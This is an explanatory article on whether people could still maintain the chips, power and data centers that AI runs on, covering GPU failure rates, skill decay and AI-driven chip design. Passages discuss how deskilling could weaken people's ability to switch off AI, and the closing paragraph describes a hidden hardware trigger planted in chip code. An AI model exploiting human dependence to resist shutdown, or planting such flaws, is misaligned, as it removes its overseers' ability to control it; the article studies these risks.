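# Human ability to maintain the chips, power and data centers that AI runs on

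## What AI runs on and who keeps it working

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants are software that runs on equipment people design, build, operate and repair. The "AI stack" is the chips, power supply and data centers that AI runs on, together with the factories and trades that build and repair them. Companies have started to hand some of this work to AI, and machine learning now helps lay out chips, adjust cooling plants and identify which parts technicians should replace. Human ability to maintain the stack means what people could still do if those tools were off. It matters because an AI system that depends on human repairers cannot run for long without their cooperation, and because people who have forgotten how to do the repairs cannot easily switch off an AI that they need to keep their own power and computers running.

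### From a question back to the power station

A question typed into a chatbot travels over fiber-optic cable to a data center, a warehouse-like building full of servers. The server that answers it holds several AI accelerators, chips that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia sells most of those. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on machine repair at Google, describes a typical machine as having perhaps eight GPUs on a tray, plus ordinary processors, memory, network switches, a motherboard and many kinds of cable. A technician can pull out and replace more than 100 of its parts, and if one of them fails, the whole machine stops working.

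Data center technicians pull and replace hardware. Site reliability engineers, who mostly work at a screen, watch the fleet for trouble and decide which machines to take out of service. At Google, monitoring software takes a suspect machine offline, and a test suite stresses it for many hours. If the machine fails, a neural network called HardwareDx uses the test results and a map of how the parts connect to choose a repair. A technician carries out the repair, and the machine goes back to testing. After a set number of failed rounds, expert technicians take over the diagnosis. People originally diagnosed all the faults, and later engineers wrote rules by hand for each hardware model. Wen and colleagues put HardwareDx in more than 50 clusters and credit it with cutting downtime by 18.3% on GPU machines and 16.1% on TPUs, compared with the hand-written rules.

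Nearly all the electricity that a server draws turns into heat, so a cooling plant of pumps, fans, chillers and pipework stands next to the server halls. Refrigeration mechanics and facility technicians run the plant, clean its filters, treat its water and replace bearings before they seize. Power comes in through a substation, where transformers step the voltage down, and passes through switchgear and a bank of batteries. In an outage, the batteries supply power for the seconds it takes backup generators to start. Electricians maintain this equipment, and specialists test the protective relays that cut off faulty circuits.

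Outside the data center, line workers repair the wires and control-room operators keep the supply of electricity equal to demand at every moment. AI makes this balancing harder than most customers do. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained a large language model, reports that power use swung by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of GPUs paused or restarted together. Power stations have their own operators and mechanics, and in a nuclear plant a regulator has examined and licensed the people at the reactor controls. If the whole grid goes down, a small group of people has to restart it with generators that need no outside electricity, a process called black start.

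### From the chip back to its designers

The accelerator in the server has a separate supply chain. The last stage is packaging, in which a factory joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors* describes the result as a sandwich in which processor and memory dies sit on a thin layer of wiring, that layer sits on an organic base, and the base is soldered to a circuit board. Packaging engineers work on the thousands of bonds between the layers, which can warp or break because the materials expand by different amounts as they heat up.

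A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers before they are packaged. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over several months. Process engineers choose the settings for each step, and equipment technicians keep the machines within tolerance. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML's field service engineers install, repair and tune them at the customer's site. A design team spends a year or more on the circuit before manufacturing starts. Its work includes floorplanning, which is deciding where the large blocks sit on the chip, and ends with sign-off, the final set of checks before manufacture.

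Each of these steps also depends on suppliers that have little to do with computing. In their conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee mention mines, logging, and the people who climb telephone poles to replace fiber. Lee says these jobs are spread around the world, so a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody in Chile. He and Cotra disagree widely about how many people all this work requires.

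### Tacit knowledge and manual fallback

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and have not fully written down. Lee offers a thought experiment in which every employee of the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular defect. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating those workers is profitable. She adds that a capable enough system could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. People could do the same, though more slowly.

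Manual fallback is people's ability to run, repair or restart a system with its AI and automation switched off. If a cooling plant's control software crashes, technicians with manual fallback can do more than restart the software. They can walk to the pump room, read the water temperature off a gauge, start the standby pump from its own panel and set the valves by hand.

When its AI service is down, Google's repair system falls back on the old hand-written rules, which are also software. Those rules need constant maintenance, and each new hardware model needs a new set. Wen and colleagues present avoiding that work as a main benefit of their system, and they are surely right that it takes a lot of labor. But a backup of this kind works only as long as people keep writing and updating the rules.

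### How fast the hardware fails

The longest public record of GPUs wearing out comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) reports that Titan did better than planned for its first two years, with about one GPU-related job failure a week, and that failures began to climb in mid-2015. At the peak, Titan was losing 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU, a rate that would have disabled almost a quarter of the machine in a year. Staff from Oak Ridge, Nvidia and the manufacturer Cray traced the failures to the circuit card rather than the GPU chip. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, silver sulfide was corroding a resistor, and heat and heavy use were associated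 with earlier failure.

Even after the cause was known, technicians could not easily repair the cards, and Nvidia no longer made that model, so at first Oak Ridge could plan to replace only some of them. Suppliers eventually found or manufactured more, and by July 2017 staff had replaced 9,500 cards. They chose which ones to replace using a predictive model from Nvidia that took into account age, position in the room and exposure to heat. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed 19,319 GPUs from the older batch and counted 4,220 failures, or 22%, many of them after about three and a half years of service. The underlying failure rate was probably higher, since staff removed some cards before they could fail.

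The other commonly quoted figure comes from Meta's training run for Llama 3. Over 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and Meta attributed about 78% of the stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. An interruption doesn't always mean a part has to be replaced, since a GPU that reports a memory error may work again after a reset. The whole run needed significant manual intervention three times. A later Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware again caused 78% of them, and GPU memory was the largest single cause. The paper estimates a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster of 504 GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days, a slightly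 higher rate per GPU than Llama 3's.

Software now handles most hardware failures during training. When one GPU fails in a conventional training run, the whole run stops and restarts. Salpekar and colleagues let the healthy groups of GPUs continue while the broken group recovered, which raised useful training time from 44% to 80% at the scale of 100,000 GPUs. The failures left for people are rarer and harder to diagnose. In their 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, which include chips silently computing wrong answers. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and an investigation could take from hours to several days. In one case, the clue was a sudden jump in 32 neighboring values out of two trillion.

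*Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a reliability study of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, found that errors on the supercomputer Delta wasted 320 GPU-hours of computing time. The longest-lasting 5% of errors accounted for 291 of those hours.

Published figures for permanent losses are harder to find. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) follows a cluster of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs through a year of use. It had 58 incidents, and restarts or resets cleared 50. The other eight needed a new device, and the paper divides eight by 128 to get an annual failure rate of 6.25%. But five of the eight were ordinary processors and two were network cards, so only one GPU died, which is under 1%. For network cards in a large cloud fleet, *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) gives 0.2 to 0.9 failures per 1,000 servers a month, excluding known incidents. When technicians tried unplugging and refitting the company's own card,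 it solved the problem 63% of the time. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much higher hardware failure rates from IBM's experience, 2 to 5% a month, and many of those failures needed the vendor to make the repair. These figures can all be right because owners count different things, and a fault that a vendor can fix in a week amounts to a permanent loss only if the vendor never comes.

### If nobody replaced anything

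If a share *f* of the working chips fails permanently each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after *t* years is (1−*f*)^*t*. Half the chips will have failed after ln(0.5)/ln(1−*f*) years, which is about 7.3 years at a 9% annual failure rate and about 23 years at 3%.

The 9% figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, which took the GPU and memory interruptions in the Llama 3 run and scaled them up to a year. The figure is pessimistic because it counts every interruption as a failed processor. It may also be based on an error. Meta's table lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and gives their share as 30.1%, but 30.1% of the 419 interruptions is 126, and using 126 in the same calculation gives closer to 8%. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* argues for lower rates. It points out that over 95% of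 Titan's best-cooled GPUs survived three years, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which date from 2020. The executive's remark is weak evidence. The Titan data is better, but it comes from older chips that use less power.

The formula also flatters an abandoned fleet, because chips sit in machines. If one dead GPU disables a machine of eight, and nobody is there to move the good ones into another machine, then the share of machines still whole is (1−*f*)^(8*t*). This is the fourth column:

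| Chips lost per year | Chips left after 5 years | Half the chips gone after | Half the eight-GPU machines down after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 69 years | 8.6 years |
| 3% | 86% | 23 years | 2.8 years |
| 9% | 62% | 7.3 years | 11 months |

The last column is a worst case, because software can sometimes route around a dead GPU. The gap between the last two columns is roughly how much a technician with a screwdriver and no new parts can contribute. Real failures also don't arrive at a steady rate. Titan ran well for two years and then lost cards by the dozen from a shared defect, which a constant *f* would not have predicted.

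Cooling or power failures would stop a neglected site before chip failures did. Chips fail one at a time, and each failure takes out one machine. A failed chilled-water system or substation transformer takes down everything that depends on it, and a hall of running servers overheats quickly once cooling stops. Designers guard against this with spares. Semiconductor Engineering describes redundant cooling units and power feeds, with batteries or generators to back up the grid connection. These allow time for repairs but don't replace them. When one pump fails, a second takes over, and the site then has no spare until a mechanic rebuilds the first. Generators run until their fuel is gone, and someone has to deliver more. If the wider grid lost its operators too, there would be no outside power to wait for.

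Of the 678 training interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list, two came from system cooling. Those logs come from sites with a full maintenance crew, which keeps such failures rare, so the low count does not show that cooling matters little. A single outage can do wide harm, as when a ten-hour outage at one Illinois data center stopped worldwide trading in currencies and commodities, though Semiconductor Engineering does not give the cause.

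Some of these jobs would be much harder than others for people who had let AI do most of the work. Refitting a network card by following instructions takes little practice. Finding seven bad machines among thousands, or working out that a resistor is corroding, takes experience with many earlier faults. Rebuilding a pump or restarting a grid takes people who have done it, or at least rehearsed it, with the automation off.

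## How handing upkeep to AI erodes human skill

Technicians learn to diagnose strange faults by diagnosing a lot of ordinary ones. If AI takes over the ordinary ones, people may gradually lose the ability to diagnose the strange ones. Several writers fear that, as skills fade this way, each job people hand over makes the next one easier to hand over and harder to take back.

### The loop

Suppose a company runs its own cooling plants and buys software that finds faults more cheaply than its mechanics do. The mechanics find fewer faults themselves, so they get slower at it. The company needs fewer of them and takes on fewer apprentices, who mostly learn to follow the software's instructions. After some years the manufacturer notices that hardly anyone reads the gauges, and leaves them off the next model, along with the panel for starting pumps by hand. To go back to human diagnosis, the company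 would now have to refit the equipment, find mechanics, who are scarce, and put up with slow repairs while they learn. When a vendor offers software that also orders the parts and schedules the work, the company has little reason to refuse, since most of the people who could have done that work have left.

The story could come true without bad intentions from anyone, including the AI. But each step is a separate claim, and some could be wrong. The mechanics might practise on purpose, or a regulator might require manual controls.

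Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar loop for whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because both need human labor, and that this incentive will weaken as AI replaces that labor. They argue that firms would hand work to AI because those that insist on close human oversight will lose ground to those that don't, and because a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. They also argue that one handover encourages another, because companies that profit from AI will use their money to fight rules and attitudes that hinder its adoption.

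Kulveit and colleagues' most useful idea for upkeep is "anticipatory disinvestment". If people expect AI to take over a trade, firms spend less on training and young people choose other work, so the trade shrinks before AI can do the job. The shortage of workers then becomes a reason to automate. This could happen even if the forecast were wrong, leaving the trade without apprentices or machines to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues base this argument on incentives and have no data on any particular trade. Incentives also work in the other direction, since scarce workers can charge more and high pay attracts apprentices.

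The paper mostly leaves out how people would lose the skills for upkeep. It doesn't discuss how quickly people forget a skill, or whether manufacturers will stop building machines that people can work by hand. It comes closest when it suggests that laws drafted by AI might suit machines better than human readers. In its most extreme scenario, infrastructure that people need falls into disrepair because they can no longer pay for it, which could happen even if plenty of mechanics still knew how to fix it.

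Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a similar argument in a few paragraphs of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. They argue that competition forces everyone to use AI once some do, and that when AI sets the pace of business, only more AI can keep up. Under the heading "Irreversible Entanglement", they say that removing AI from essential infrastructure will come to risk collapse, that "people lose the skills needed to reassert command", and that the cost of switching AI off will keep growing. They compare this with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense cost.

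They argue briefly for the competitive pressure but assert the loss of skill without argument. The comparison with the grid doesn't support the loss of skill, because modern societies can't do without electricity but still have people who know how to run a grid. Dependence makes it disruptive to switch something off, whereas deskilling makes it hard to cope afterwards, and a society can be dependent without being deskilled.

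### What automation leaves for people to do

Psychologists were studying how people lose skills to automation long before AI became a concern. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account, covers industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Designers who think human operators are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave the operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Often that means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Operators then have to handle the rare, hard cases, usually when something has already gone wrong, without the everyday work that would have prepared them.

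Bainbridge gives the example of an operator moving an industrial process to a new level. An experienced operator does it smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Somebody who has spent years watching the automatic controls may perform like the beginner, and then can't easily tell whether a fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the swings. Diagnosis also suffers, because people recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it. Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching sticks without practical exercises.

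Watching the machine doesn't preserve the skill either, because even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it.

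She was also concerned that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations couldn't be expected to have. If so, automation can look safer than it is until the older staff retire. Google's repair system, HardwareDx, divides work in much the way she describes. Its neural network chooses the repairs, and expert technicians step in after repeated failures. Those experts still get regular practice on hard cases, but it is less clear where their successors will get practice on easier ones first.

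Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them a simulator. Operators may welcome the manual control, as she knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators switching it to manual. Simulators can't rehearse faults that nobody has thought of, so she wants training to concentrate on general strategies. She also recommends hard-wired displays for the most important readings, in case the computer that draws the other displays fails. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automation rarely needs a person but may need the most spending on training, which is awkward for a company that automated to save on staff.

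She found that people were impressive problem solvers when they had time but much less effective when they were rushed. This is a bigger problem when a server hall overheats than when a server dies, because an overheating hall needs a quick response.

### How fast people forget

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned something, stopped practising and took a test later. They measured the loss in standard deviations, meaning that they divided the drop in the average score by the typical spread of scores. Their breakdown by time since training uses 178 of the results:

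| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 1.27 puts the average person below about 90% of the scores that people achieved straight after training. That is a big loss, but the table doesn't reliably show how it builds up over time. People appear to have forgotten more after two weeks than after a year, probably because the rows mix very different tasks. Half of the results cover a week or less, and only three cover more than a year. The paper's abstract gives the loss after a year as 1.4, which doesn't match the table. About 88% of the results come from laboratories.

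Performance declined by 0.75 on physical tasks and by 1.15 on cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making. People lost much more accuracy than speed. The decline was 2.07 when the test conditions differed from those of the training, compared with 0.94 when they were similar. The larger figure is based on only four results, but it is worrying because emergencies rarely resemble the training.

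*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review of 1,344 results from 457 reports about skills that involve movement, estimates that people who stop practising lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. An out-of-practice technician may therefore still work quickly but make more mistakes, which is dangerous around high voltage.

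Losses after workplace training are milder. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results from 35 manuscripts and found an average loss of 0.38. After the first day, average losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap.

All three reviews are mainly about people who learned something and then stopped using it, who are very different from a mechanic with twenty years in the trade. Earlier reviewers thought that practice beyond basic competence was one of the best protections against forgetting. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but just 30 of their results reported how much extra practice people had, and the amounts didn't vary much. Experienced workers probably forget more slowly than these figures imply. The new recruits who would have to replace them may be more like the people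 in the experiments.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because they work regularly while automation does much of the flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from an older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but were significantly worse at remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognizing abnormal situations.

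Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 hours of flying, in a simulator for about five hours. The pilots flew with full automation, with some of it off, and by hand without the autopilot or the flight director, which tells a pilot what control inputs to make. Only two said they ever practised with all of these aids off, but the group's handling held up reasonably well. On the arrival, the pilots flying without the aids strayed from their assigned course once in 48 opportunities.

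Pilots did worse with partial automation than with none in one phase, when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. Those steering by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on missed their target speed 12 times out of 32, compared with 2 out of 32 for those flying without the aids. Casner and colleagues suspect that the automatic throttle, or pilots' understanding of it, causes problems when pilots use it without the autopilot.

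The pilots did worse at navigation, which they had to do with radio beacons, an older method that all 16 had learned and none still practised. All but one could tune the beacon, but they missed assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet in five of 32 cases, with an average error of 4,686 feet in those cases. The experimenters also disabled the warning system and introduced instrument failures, which the pilots had trouble recognizing. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these cognitive tasks.

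The study is small and has no comparison group of pilots who had kept practising the old methods, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the weakness came from automation. Its results do fit the older experiment and the gap between physical and cognitive tasks in Arthur and colleagues' review. This is discouraging for the AI stack, because AI tools tend to take over diagnosis first and leave technicians to replace the parts, so technicians stop practising the skill that fades faster. Experiments on AI-assisted learning give more direct evidence on whether AI help also stops beginners from learning to diagnose.

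### When a lost skill matters

Societies often lose skills, mostly without harm. Kulveit and colleagues mention weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic as tasks that machines took over while people moved on to other work. Few pilots need to navigate by radio beacon if the flight computer nearly always works, and they can use the practice hours for other things. On this view, people could also forget how to diagnose a chiller without much harm.

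Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI is different because it could do nearly all cognitive work, leaving people no better work to move on to. That may be right about jobs, but it doesn't explain why forgetting how to repair a chiller would be worse than forgetting how to weave.

Losing a maintenance skill to AI matters more when the AI depends on the equipment being maintained. A power loom works whether or not anyone remembers how to weave by hand, but software that diagnoses a cooling plant runs on servers that need cooling. If the plant fails and takes the software down with it, people will have to diagnose the fault themselves, which they can't do if they have lost the skill.

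AI's dependence on the infrastructure it helps repair matters less for everyday faults. A model running in Finland can diagnose a chiller in Iowa, so the failure of one site needn't take the diagnostic tool with it. The AI becomes unavailable for repairs when a failure reaches every place where it runs, such as a long regional blackout or a software fault that many sites share. It also becomes unavailable if people decide to switch it off, so lost repair skills could weaken people's control over AI. Grid operators already handle a similar circular dependence by keeping people and generators ready to restart the grid without outside power, known as a black start.

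People also don't have to use a skill at work to keep it. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of skill-retention research, points out that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real in their careers. Armies pay for that readiness, but a data center operator might not unless a customer or regulator required it.

How exposed a particular skill is depends on the answers to four questions:

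1. How often do people practise it without AI? Drills count as well as real work, but going by the 2025 estimates, one drill a year may be too few for a task that demands accuracy. Practice at swapping parts does not count as practice at finding the fault.
2. How many people hold it, and how long does a replacement take to train? If a trade has thousands of members spread over many employers, it can lose some every year and recover. A specialty with a few dozen experts may not survive a wave of retirements.
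3. Can people still work the equipment by hand? Skilled mechanics can't do much with a pump that has no gauge and no local controls, or with a machine that starts only on a command from software that is down.
4. How soon does its absence bite? When cooling stops, the only people who can help are those already nearby and in practice. If nobody can make new chips, the existing ones wear out over years, which may leave time for people to relearn some of the work.

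## Chips laid out and checked by machine learning

Chip designers do nearly all their work on computers, so AI can take over more of their job than it can of a refrigeration mechanic's. Mistakes in chip design also stay hidden longer. An overheating server hall sets off an alarm within minutes, but a design flaw may not show until the first chips come back from the fab months later.

### From a specification to a layout

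Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, estimate that a leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million to bring to market and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. The work runs through these steps:

| Step | What comes out of it | What AI does in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | A description of what the chip must do and how it divides the work | Agents draft a design from a short brief; people set the goals |
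| Hardware code | A description of the circuit in a language such as Verilog | Agents write and revise it |
| Verification | Evidence that the code does what the specification asks | Agents write tests and trace bugs |
| Logic synthesis | A netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections | Agents run conventional software and change the code if the result is too slow |
| Floorplanning | Positions for the large blocks, mostly memories | Software that learns by trial and error places the blocks on some chips |
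| Placement and routing | Positions for millions of gates and the wires between them | Agents operate conventional software |
| Sign-off | Final reports on timing, power and the fab's manufacturing rules | Conventional software does the checking |

The three work at Verkor, a start-up whose AI agent, also called Design Conductor, takes a design through the whole sequence. They gave it a 219-word request for a small processor based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The agent wrote a plan, then the Verilog, then a test for each module. It then ran programs on both its design and Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator, and compared the results.

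In one test the processor stored a wrong value. The agent searched the simulation's record of signals and found the cause. When a program jumped to a new place, the processor carried out the instructions it had already fetched from the old one instead of discarding them.

After 12 hours, the agent had finished the layout for a 1.48 GHz processor, slightly below the requested 1.6 GHz. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to a 2011 Intel Celeron's. They do not report having the chip manufactured, and the layout uses ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometer process.

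Krishna and colleagues sell the agent, but they are open about its mistakes. Verilog describes parts that all work at once, but the language models sometimes treated it like ordinary software that runs line by line. In one case the agent assumed that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter path for the signal. When the design was too slow, the agent tried a major restructuring before looking for simpler explanations. Timing reports from conventional software eventually exposed these errors. They conclude that experienced human architects remain critical.

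Other work in 2025 and 2026 shows a similar division of labor. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents wrote and verified the code. The agents' recorded activity includes 115 simulations but only four runs on a physical circuit board. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI agents for chip design, describes agents proposing solutions that conventional solvers then verify, because the agents don't calculate timing or power themselves. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 tasks in physical design, the stage that turns a netlist into a layout, and found a substantial gap between understanding the concepts and doing the work with real tools. Companies have released stronger models since that result came out in June.

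### How AlphaChip places blocks

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known use of machine learning in chip design, and the most disputed. It handles floorplanning, the placement of a chip's large blocks. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) treats this task as a one-player game. The board is an empty chip divided into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average. The program places the large blocks one at a time, from biggest to smallest. Before each move, a filter removes the squares where the block would not fit or would make the area too crowded, and a neural network chooses among the rest.

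Once the large blocks are placed, a conventional method places the small gates, which it has grouped into a few thousand clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull clusters together and makes overlapping clusters repel each other. The program scores the layout only after this step. Every earlier move gets a score of zero, so the network needs to complete a great many layouts to learn which moves were good.

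To choose well, the network needs information about which parts are connected. A graph neural network provides this by representing each block or cluster as a node and each connection as an edge. Each node starts with a list of numbers for properties such as its type and size. The graph network calculates a new list for each edge from the lists of the two nodes it joins, then gives each node the average of its edges' lists. After several rounds, a node's numbers reflect parts of the circuit several connections away. The same calculation works on any netlist, so training on old chips can help the network with a new one.

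The score is a negative cost:

reward = −(*W* + *λC* + *γD*)

*W* is the estimated wire length. For each group of connected points, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains them and adds its width to its height, counted in grid squares. Points at (2, 3), (5, 4) and (3, 8) span four columns and six rows, so their estimated wire length is 10. *C* is congestion, the average crowding of wires in the most congested 10% of the grid. *D* is density, how tightly components fill the squares. The constants *λ* and *γ* set how much congestion and density matter, respectively. The 2020 version set a fixed limit on density, while Google's released code made density part of the cost.

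Engineers ultimately want a fast, small chip that uses little power, and none of these directly measures that. Checking a layout's speed, size and power means running commercial design software for hours, sometimes over a day. Mirhoseini and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of examples, so they wanted a score they could compute in milliseconds. Much of the dispute is about how well this quick score predicts the design software's results.

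### The dispute over AlphaChip

In a 2021 *Nature* paper, the Google team claimed that its method took under six hours to produce floorplans as good as or better than those of human experts on all key metrics. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the layouts "superhuman". *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one version of its fifth-generation TPU, 15 in another, 25 in the sixth generation and seven in its Axion processor. Ricursive Intelligence (2026), a start-up that Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded, says four TPU generations have used AlphaChip.

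The first challenge came from Google researchers, who claimed in 2022 that simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, did better when properly set up. Annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements and accepts some bad changes early on to avoid getting stuck. Google declined to publish their paper after an internal committee found that the experiments didn't support its claims. A team at the University of California, San Diego presented a similar conclusion at a conference in 2023. Igor Markov, a co-author of the internal paper, then published a critical review that drew on both.

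Goldie and colleagues reply that the San Diego team severely weakened the method in its tests. AlphaChip's main advantage is that it learns from earlier chips, but the team did not train it on any beforehand, an omission Goldie's group compares to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. The team also used 26 programs to collect experience where Google used 512, used half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested on chips based on older manufacturing processes. Goldie and colleagues also object that Markov did not disclose his part in one of the papers he reviewed, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Markov had accused them of poor research practices, including cherry-picking, which they deny. *Nature* investigated, and in September 2024 it published an addendum to their paper and left the original claims in place.

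In a blind test that Google ran on its own chips in 2020, engineers ranked unlabeled layouts for 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip's layouts reportedly beat one commercial tool's 13 to 4 and another's 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Human experts came second overall. This is the strongest evidence in AlphaChip's favor, but Google hasn't published the layouts, so nobody outside the company can check it.

The San Diego team then repeated its experiments to answer most of these objections. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, peer-reviewed version published at the end of 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues started from a model that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. They doubled the training length, raised the number of collecting programs to 256 and added 7-nanometer test cases. They still used eight GPUs, citing a later paper by Google researchers that recommended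 that setup.

Across nine tests, annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven. AlphaChip did better on timing in five, going by the results table, though the text counts six. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measurements in five cases out of six. These are the results for one of them, a four-core processor in a 45-nanometer process. The last column adds up how late signals arrive, so lower is better:

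| Method | Effort | Total wire (meters) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 21,507 CPU-hours | 33.2 | 1,487 |
| Simulated annealing | 896 CPU-hours | 28.9 | 3,013 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 2.6 CPU-hours | 23.1 | 356 |
| Human experts | under 12 hours | 25.9 | 322 |

Cheng and colleagues also compared the quick scores of 30 AlphaChip layouts with their final measurements. On a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated, the quick score had a correlation of 0.40 with wire length and only 0.09 with total lateness. Goldie and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this point by saying that a weak but positive correlation is normal in machine learning. That's a fair point, but the quick score doesn't help much if its ranking on timing is close to random.

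As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results from outside Google. Google says a second team of its own reproduced them. AlphaChip may work well on TPU blocks after training on earlier TPUs but poorly on other designers' chips. The public evidence does not support calling it superhuman in general.

The result is fairly reassuring for human skill. A company that lost AlphaChip could go back to commercial tools and its own experts, as most of the industry still does. Google DeepMind puts the human effort at weeks or months, far longer than the 12 hours in the San Diego tests, so the change might still delay a large chip. Some people would also have to stay in practice. Goldie and colleagues mention that Google's TPU engineers took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts, even after it was beating them on the metrics, which presumably kept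 people doing the work for longer.

### What engineers know about a layout that works

Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports a story from AlphaChip's creators about a doughnut-shaped layout that surprised engineers before it proved better. If the story is true, the engineers could know from the reports that the layout passed its checks without knowing why the shape worked well. Whether they need to know why depends on what they have to do next.

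Engineers may have to debug a chip that doesn't work. In the 2024 survey that the Wilson Research Group ran for Siemens, which sells verification software, only 14% of chip projects produced a working chip on the first attempt, down from 24% two years earlier. The survey relies on companies' own reports, and it can't show whether AI contributed to the decline. Designs normally go through sign-off checks before manufacturing, so passing those checks doesn't guarantee a working chip.

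Debugging a finished chip is harder than debugging a simulation. Design Conductor could search a record of the signals inside its simulated processor, but engineers with a physical chip see only what reaches the pins and a limited set of built-in test circuits. They have to guess at a cause and design an experiment to test it, which requires knowing what each part of the circuit is for. Hardware code that nobody on the team has read makes this much harder. A strange floorplan matters less, because the netlist still identifies every gate.

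A planted flaw is worse, because whoever planted it will have tried to make it pass the tests. Suppose someone adds a few gates that unlock protected memory when the chip receives a particular 128-bit number. Random tests would almost certainly never produce that number. If the attacker adds the gates to the layout, software that compares the layout with the netlist should report them, however odd the floorplan looks. But if the gates are added in the Verilog, the netlist and layout will include them too, and no comparison between the three will reveal them. To find them, a person or a trustworthy AI has to read the code and ask why those lines are there.

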